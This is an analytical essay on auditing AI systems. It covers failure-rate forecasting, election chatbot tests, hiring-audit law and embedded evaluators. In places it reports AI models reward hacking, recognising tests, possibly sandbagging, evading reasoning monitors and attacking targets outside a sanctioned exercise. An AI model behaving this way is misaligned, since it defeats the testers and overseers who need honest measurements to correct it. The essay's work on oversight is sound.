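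This is the best published evidence that a test can predict a failure rate, but in the most careful trial, assuming that nothing would change since the last model worked about as well. In that trial, on GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. The simulation was more accurate than the no-change assumption in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better overall. The rate had changed substantially in 11 categories, the ones that would surprise an insurer, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of those. A fivefold error is also large for pricing. In the earlier premium example, it would put the price anywhere from $31,200 to $780,000.

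The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Although the method badly underestimated how often this failure occurred, Williams and colleagues show that auditing the simulated replies would have revealed it before GPT-5.1 came out. They trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in software tools, and estimate that with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

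The sample left out business accounts, programs that use OpenAI's models through its API, and conversations with attached files. Many of an AI insurer's clients would fall into those groups. Outsiders cannot see the private conversations, but Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats, were still informative, though weaker. That is encouraging for independent auditors of general chatbots, but WildChat would help less with a bank's assistant, because the bank's customers ask about different things.

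Firms that deploy AI also simulate their own customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank tests changes to its customer-service agents on batches of 100 simulated conversations, which take under ten minutes. The paper reports that this caught failed calls to software tools and a faulty server configuration, but it presents the method as an aid to development decisions that does not perfectly reproduce real service. That limited claim is appropriate, because even if all 100 conversations went well and were representative, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3%. Nubank's engineers can accept that uncertainty because they also monitor what happens with real customers.

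### Conditions that must hold outside the test

Every rate in these studies is a forecast about later use, which may differ. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more over the life of one model than between successive models, although changes to ChatGPT's hidden instructions may explain part of this. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by the European Commission's research centre of about 100 studies, also criticises reliance on one-time tests, which cannot capture how models interact with people and with other systems.

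The judge's accuracy matters more as failures become rarer. If it misses half of all failures, 3,000 clean results are consistent with a failure rate of up to 2 in 1,000, rather than 1 in 1,000. False alarms make failures look more common than they are. If a fault occurs in 1 in 10,000 uses and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good answers, about ten of every eleven flags are false. OpenAI's monitor grades misbehaviour by its coding agent, Codex, from 0 to 4, and has only ever given a 4 by mistake or in artificial tests. Comparing a forecast with the rate measured after release does not solve this problem, because a judge that misses the same kinds of failure both times will make the forecast look accurate.

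The model may also change between testing and release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of whether OpenAI's newest model would help people evade the screening that guards against biological misuse. With the separate filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with all the production safeguards had refused throughout. An insurer who saw only the first result would have greatly overestimated the released product's failure rate.

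The hardest condition to check is that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. An image generator like Stable Diffusion cannot work out who is asking, so this problem does not affect its failure rates. A language model, however, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Apollo Research's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The figure for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting was 27.7%. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

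If a model misbehaved only when it did not suspect a test, the true failure rate would be twice the measured rate if it recognised half of its tests, and 20 times the measured rate if it recognised 95% of them. Nobody knows what share of tests a model really recognises, because it can notice a test without writing that it has. According to Transformer, a publication on AI, OpenAI also admitted that if Astra deliberately underperformed in secret, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

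Awareness of being tested can also raise the measured failure rate, since a model that believes nothing real is at stake may be more careless. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how far this influenced its behaviour. The 12% rate could therefore overstate how often Astra would attack such targets on a real network.

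Tests built from real conversations reduce the problem but don't remove it. Williams and colleagues found that models in the GPT-5 series showed about as much test awareness in simulation as in real traffic. OpenAI later replayed 54,218 Codex tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning showed test awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so part of the gap may be due to Astra rather than the simulation.

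In that test, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or 0.063% of tasks, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. Among tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at the main severity level. These results make it reasonably likely that Astra is the better behaved of the two, but they give weaker support for 0.063% as a failure rate that a regulator or insurer could use.

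*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that the new Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects future versions to recognise every test unless OpenAI changes course. The evidence does not support a prediction that strong, but the failure rate measured on each new model will need a larger allowance for these behaviours than the rate for the model before it.

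### When one failure is enough

Proof that a failure exists can justify a ban or a recall, however rare the failure is, where the law forbids an outcome altogether or where one case would be a disaster. If a model gives a stranger workable instructions for a nerve agent, a regulator doesn't need to know whether it does so once in a thousand attempts or once in a million before acting. One example is also enough to disprove a developer's claim that something never happens. OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's finding without an estimate of how often real users would make such requests.

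For language models, some proof of failure is nearly always available. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts which a model almost always refuses still have a small chance of success, so a persistent attacker can get through eventually. They also warn that programs which optimise for failures can find ones too rare to occur in practice. If a single failure of any kind were grounds for a ban, regulators would have to ban every model or choose which ones to pursue. A sensible rule would have to set a minimum severity for the failure and a limit on the effort, skill and access needed to produce it. A search can supply much of the evidence needed to apply such a rule, because it records the conditions that produced each failure.

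Proof that a failure exists can justify refusing a product but not approving one. Under a law like the proposed MONITOR Act, officials would also have to approve some products, and for that they would need an upper limit on how often failures they had not seen might occur.

Once a search has found a fault, testers can obtain that bound for it with far fewer tests. If the bank repairs its assistant and then runs 3,000 two-language refund questions without a failure, the bound for those questions is 1 in 1,000. Since such questions make up 1 in 10,000 uses, the fault now affects at most about 1 in 10 million uses. Random testing would need about 30 million results without a failure to show the same. The bank would still have to retest everything else, in case the repair had moved the failure to other questions.

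## What has happened when outsiders audited real systems

A bank can test its assistant on questions its customers have asked, but outside auditors usually have to guess what people ask. They also often have no agreement with the company whose product they are testing. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good worked under both constraints when it tested seven AI products before the US elections of November 2026.

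### Seven chatbots and the midterm elections

The nonprofit's founder described the test in October in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). The firm Dewey Digital put common voter questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. It took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the test was closer to a performance evaluation than to red teaming. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers, covering voting rules and every candidate in 63 close races.

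In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Reporting both figures is good practice because the first shows how often errors occurred and the second partly reflects how serious they were.

The average describes most of the products poorly. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The other four products averaged about 7%, assuming all seven answered the same number of questions. The testers also asked some questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. They got a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

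Anthropic disputed the method, according to NPR's November report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. It said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in the API, the developer interface used for part of the test. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results through the web interface.

Anthropic's objection is right in principle, because its app adds instructions and features that API users do not get. If the app looks up election dates on the web and the API version does not, the same question may get different answers. The nonprofit's reply largely answers the objection, but "comparable" could include fairly large differences. The nonprofit could settle the matter without Anthropic's help by asking the same questions through both interfaces on the same days and publishing the error rates for each.

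Anthropic had also run its own election tests earlier in the year, using more than 600 prompts. It found that two of its models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, searched the web for 92% and 95% of them, and concluded that the models consistently directed users to up-to-date information. But these figures measure only how often the models searched, and a model can search and still rely on an old page. The nonprofit measured whether the answers were correct, which is what a voter needs to know.

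An outside tester can measure how often a system gets answers wrong, but only the developer can measure how often users raise a topic. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations, in which about 0.51% of American conversations in the company's consumer app were specifically about elections or voting. Even if all of these were questions about how to vote, and Claude got a third of them wrong, that would be about 170 wrong answers per 100,000 conversations. The true number is presumably much lower, since many election conversations are about candidates or polls.

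People can also challenge an uninvited tester's motives. In ten races, the nonprofit asked about attacks on Democratic candidates, and Gardner mentions no matching questions about Republicans. This could matter for the nonprofit's findings on how chatbots describe candidates, but it matters little for whether Claude gave the right registration deadline.

Other testers have used different units, so their results are hard to combine. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found basic errors at rates of up to 48%. This does not necessarily contradict the 13.9%, because a whole guide has more chances for error than a single answer.

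The argument over which interface to test goes back at least to early 2024, when journalists at Proof News and researchers at the Institute for Advanced Study tested five models through APIs. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* contrasts their approach with tests that try to trick a model. They also checked companies' promises. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, OpenAI had pledged to direct people with election questions to CanIVote.org, but none of GPT-4's responses mentioned it. A broken promise is the easiest kind of finding for a regulator to use, but the testers would have had a stronger case for one if they had asked the same questions in ChatGPT. The pledge concerned what users would see, and the testers had queried the model directly.

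### Audits that a law requires

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. Most of these tools score, rank or sort applicants and are not generative, although the law could also cover a language model that ranks CVs.

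The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 30% divided by 40%, or 0.75. Anyone can understand this number, and every auditor has to calculate it the same way. But the law sets no passing score, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool.

Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that should tell applicants about the tool. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some use no such tool, and others may have decided that their tool does not "substantially" assist a decision. Because employers make that judgement themselves and no public register lists the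 tools, an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, looked at enforcement of the law in December 2025. The city department responsible for it had received only two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

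The second check is some of the best evidence here about what a regulator needs, because two groups of officials examined the same companies and reached very different conclusions. The department first had to find out which companies were using a hiring tool, and then had to examine those companies properly. A better test of the tools would not have closed the gap between the two groups' conclusions.

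The EU's Digital Services Act leaves less to the company's judgement. Online platforms and search engines that the Commission designates as having more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If the opinion is not positive, the company has a month to explain how it will respond to the recommendations. The company must also publish the audit report. It may remove confidential passages, but it must send the complete report to the Commission and the national regulator.

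These audits cover a platform's compliance with the Act, including how it assesses risks from its recommendations and advertising, but do not test generative models. Their effect is also hard to isolate. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened before the first audit reports appeared.

### Evaluators inside the companies

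OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these covered subjects from hacking to deception. Since autumn 2026, some outside evaluators have worked inside AI companies, under arrangements that also let them watch how a company works. The companies link these arrangements to their promises under the White House Accord.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They have company laptops, desks and internal tools, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly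 whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports under earlier terms, and one of those reviews shows what inside access can add. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in this version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

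Anthropic's public wording was consistent with a figure of 1.97, but most readers would probably have imagined a lower one. Nobody could have discovered the figure by prompting Claude, because it is a fact about the company's research.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

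Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and trade, then wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about METR's findings and the redactions, asking for the evidence. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December (White, 2026). White broadly agreed with METR that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic would not give the committee the unredacted report, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

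Anthropic's reason is serious, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down. But the committee has to take METR's word for the conclusion, and METR has no power to show it the figures. Under the Digital Services Act, the regulator gets the complete report whatever the public sees. To check audits of AI companies, a legislature would need a similar rule for itself or an office that works for it.

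OpenAI announced its version in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Two have described their terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

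| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff on site for six weeks |
| Subject | Models, safety practices and incidents | Whether models undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests after training |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Limited by agreed rules | Limited to an agreed subject |
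| Redaction and delay | Redaction in narrow categories set in advance | Redaction of confidential information; OpenAI can request a delay | Redaction of confidential information; OpenAI can request a delay |
| Openness about limits | May say whether redactions are justified | May explain the conditions and limits of its work | Described its conditions before starting |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors. He also points out that these terms fall short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access.

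EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot with Apollo. Apollo warned that it might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

The episode shows why Apollo had insisted on the right to explain its limits. If it reports in the spring that it found no sign of such behaviour, readers will know to give that result little weight, whereas they would have found it reassuring from an assessor that was not allowed to discuss its access.

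### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues, makes the best-known case for deeper access. An auditor who can only send prompts sees how the model responds to just the inputs they try. With white-box access, the auditor can use the model's internal calculations to search far more efficiently for inputs that cause harmful outputs, or to look for signs that the model represents information it does not express in its answers. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly. If it refuses to explain how to make a toxin, this may remove the refusal and reveal whether it has the knowledge. The test matters to anyone worried about theft of the model, because a thief could retrain it in the same way.

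Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Without it, an auditor may waste days finding a fault the developer already knows about.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents such as the breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for a long time before release, and the danger may depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Apollo also cites evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, as a reason for embedding evaluators.

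Apollo gains work if companies accept this argument, but the argument is convincing for the risks it describes. It is much less convincing for the election test. To check whether a chatbot gives voters the right deadline, an auditor needs the finished product and a reliable list of deadlines. Access to the weights would add almost nothing to that check, though it might help an engineer explain an error.

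Brundage and colleagues turn these differences into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, the best existing practice in January 2026, as the minimum for frontier AI. They propose level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

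By that description, METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks like an attempt at level 2, and Transluce's six weeks with one set of OpenAI's tests look closer to level 1. The election test doesn't fit naturally on the scale, because the testers used no private information.

A single number for an audit's assurance level would help legislators and insurers who have no time to study the auditor's methods, but it could also mislead them. The level describes how much confidence a reader can have in the auditors' conclusions, not how safe the product is, so a level 2 audit could be excellent evidence that a model is dangerous. A company could still advertise that it had "achieved level 2", and many customers would take that as a mark of safety.

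Deep access also makes a model's weights harder to protect, because every extra person who can reach them gives a thief another possible route. OpenAI therefore has its assessors work in a secure environment on its premises. Casper and colleagues suggest interfaces that would let auditors run white-box tests without copying the weights. These would protect the weights but would not help the British committee, which wanted figures on research speed that the company considers secret.

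The time an audit takes may be harder to reduce. METR published its review of the July models on 5 November, 113 days later. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a newer model can easily replace the one being assessed before a four-month assessment ends. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each conclusion and automatically withdraw the conclusion once a key assumption no longer holds. They also propose continuous automated checks on the parts of a system that change quickly, and less frequent reviews of slower-moving matters such as governance. This seems sensible, and a search program like the one Sagar and colleagues built would suit the automated checks.

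Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

A test from outside avoids most of these problems. The election testers asked products from several companies the same questions, which no evaluator embedded in one company could do, and published their results eight days before the vote. Anyone can check the results by asking Claude about a registration deadline. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of METR's new access that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter too. METR's calculation of 1.97 is probably right, but hardly anyone outside Anthropic and METR can repeat it.

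Cheap outside tests are therefore suited to checking claims about what customers see, while inside access is suited to checking claims about hidden capabilities, unreleased models or a company's own conduct. Each method can also check the other. An embedded evaluator could have told the nonprofit which safeguards were missing from the API, and could have used the nonprofit's results to decide where to look.

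### Whether the auditor is independent

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR fails a stricter test of independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that a financial auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. He adds that METR is too small for the task and that Anthropic could end its access at any time.

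Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its disagreement about the warning threshold. That disagreement is some evidence that METR will contradict its host in public, but the evidence is limited because METR still agreed with Anthropic on the larger question of whether the risk was low. The objection about power also remains. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government and have its legal powers behind them, while METR's main sanction is to publish, or to leave and explain why.

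Accenture is far larger than METR and less likely to depend on one client, but it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a damaging report about a leading model could hurt its own sales. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be able to see.

Financial auditors also take money from the companies they examine, and lawmakers have responded with detailed rules. Under the Digital Services Act, for example, an auditor may not have sold related services to the platform in the previous year, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar protections for AI, including public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between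 auditors and AI companies. OpenAI's protocols already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

These proposals also came from people with a stake in the outcome. The report's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of OpenAI's four assessors. But people who wanted easy work would be unlikely to propose a body that could stop them from working, so the proposal deserves more trust than their forecasts of how much auditing the world needs.

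The election testers and the New York students had no such ties to the companies they examined, but they also had no inside information. An auditor who needs a company's cooperation has a reason not to offend it. A law that guaranteed access would reduce that pressure more than a disclosure form could.

### What changed afterwards

The clearest case of an audit changing a product is SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra. After the test, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused the dangerous requests. The timing and content of the change both suggest that the test caused it.

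The effect of the election tests is less clear. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's election answers, but it may have planned to do so before the vote anyway. Anthropic announced in February 2024, after Proof News had run its test, that Claude would show some users a pop-up linking to a voting-information site. Proof News reports the order of events but doesn't say that the test prompted the change.

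Changes to rules or contracts are even rarer. The British committee is asking questions, which may or may not lead to a law. No insurer is known to have changed a price or an exclusion because of the election tests or the embedded assessments. But insurers keep their underwriting files private, so one could have done so without outsiders knowing.

The same problem affects the New York law. If an employer commissioned an audit, saw a ratio of 0.4 and dropped the tool without publishing the result, the law would have worked, but the students would have recorded only an employer with no audit on its website. Published cases come from auditors who had both the right and a reason to publish, so they probably include too many dramatic findings and too few problems that were fixed privately. They also lack a comparison group, and nobody has counted how many voters missed a deadline because of a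 chatbot.

Innovating for the Public Good could test its influence fairly easily by repeating its questions before the next election. If Copilot and Claude had improved much more than the products it criticised less, publicity would be a plausible cause, although the worst performers in one round often do better in the next by chance alone. A stronger test would be to send the results privately to a randomly chosen half of the companies and see whether they fixed more errors than the others before the nonprofit published the rest. With so few companies, it would take several elections to learn much, and the nonprofit would have to decide whether it could justify leaving known errors in front of voters in the meantime.
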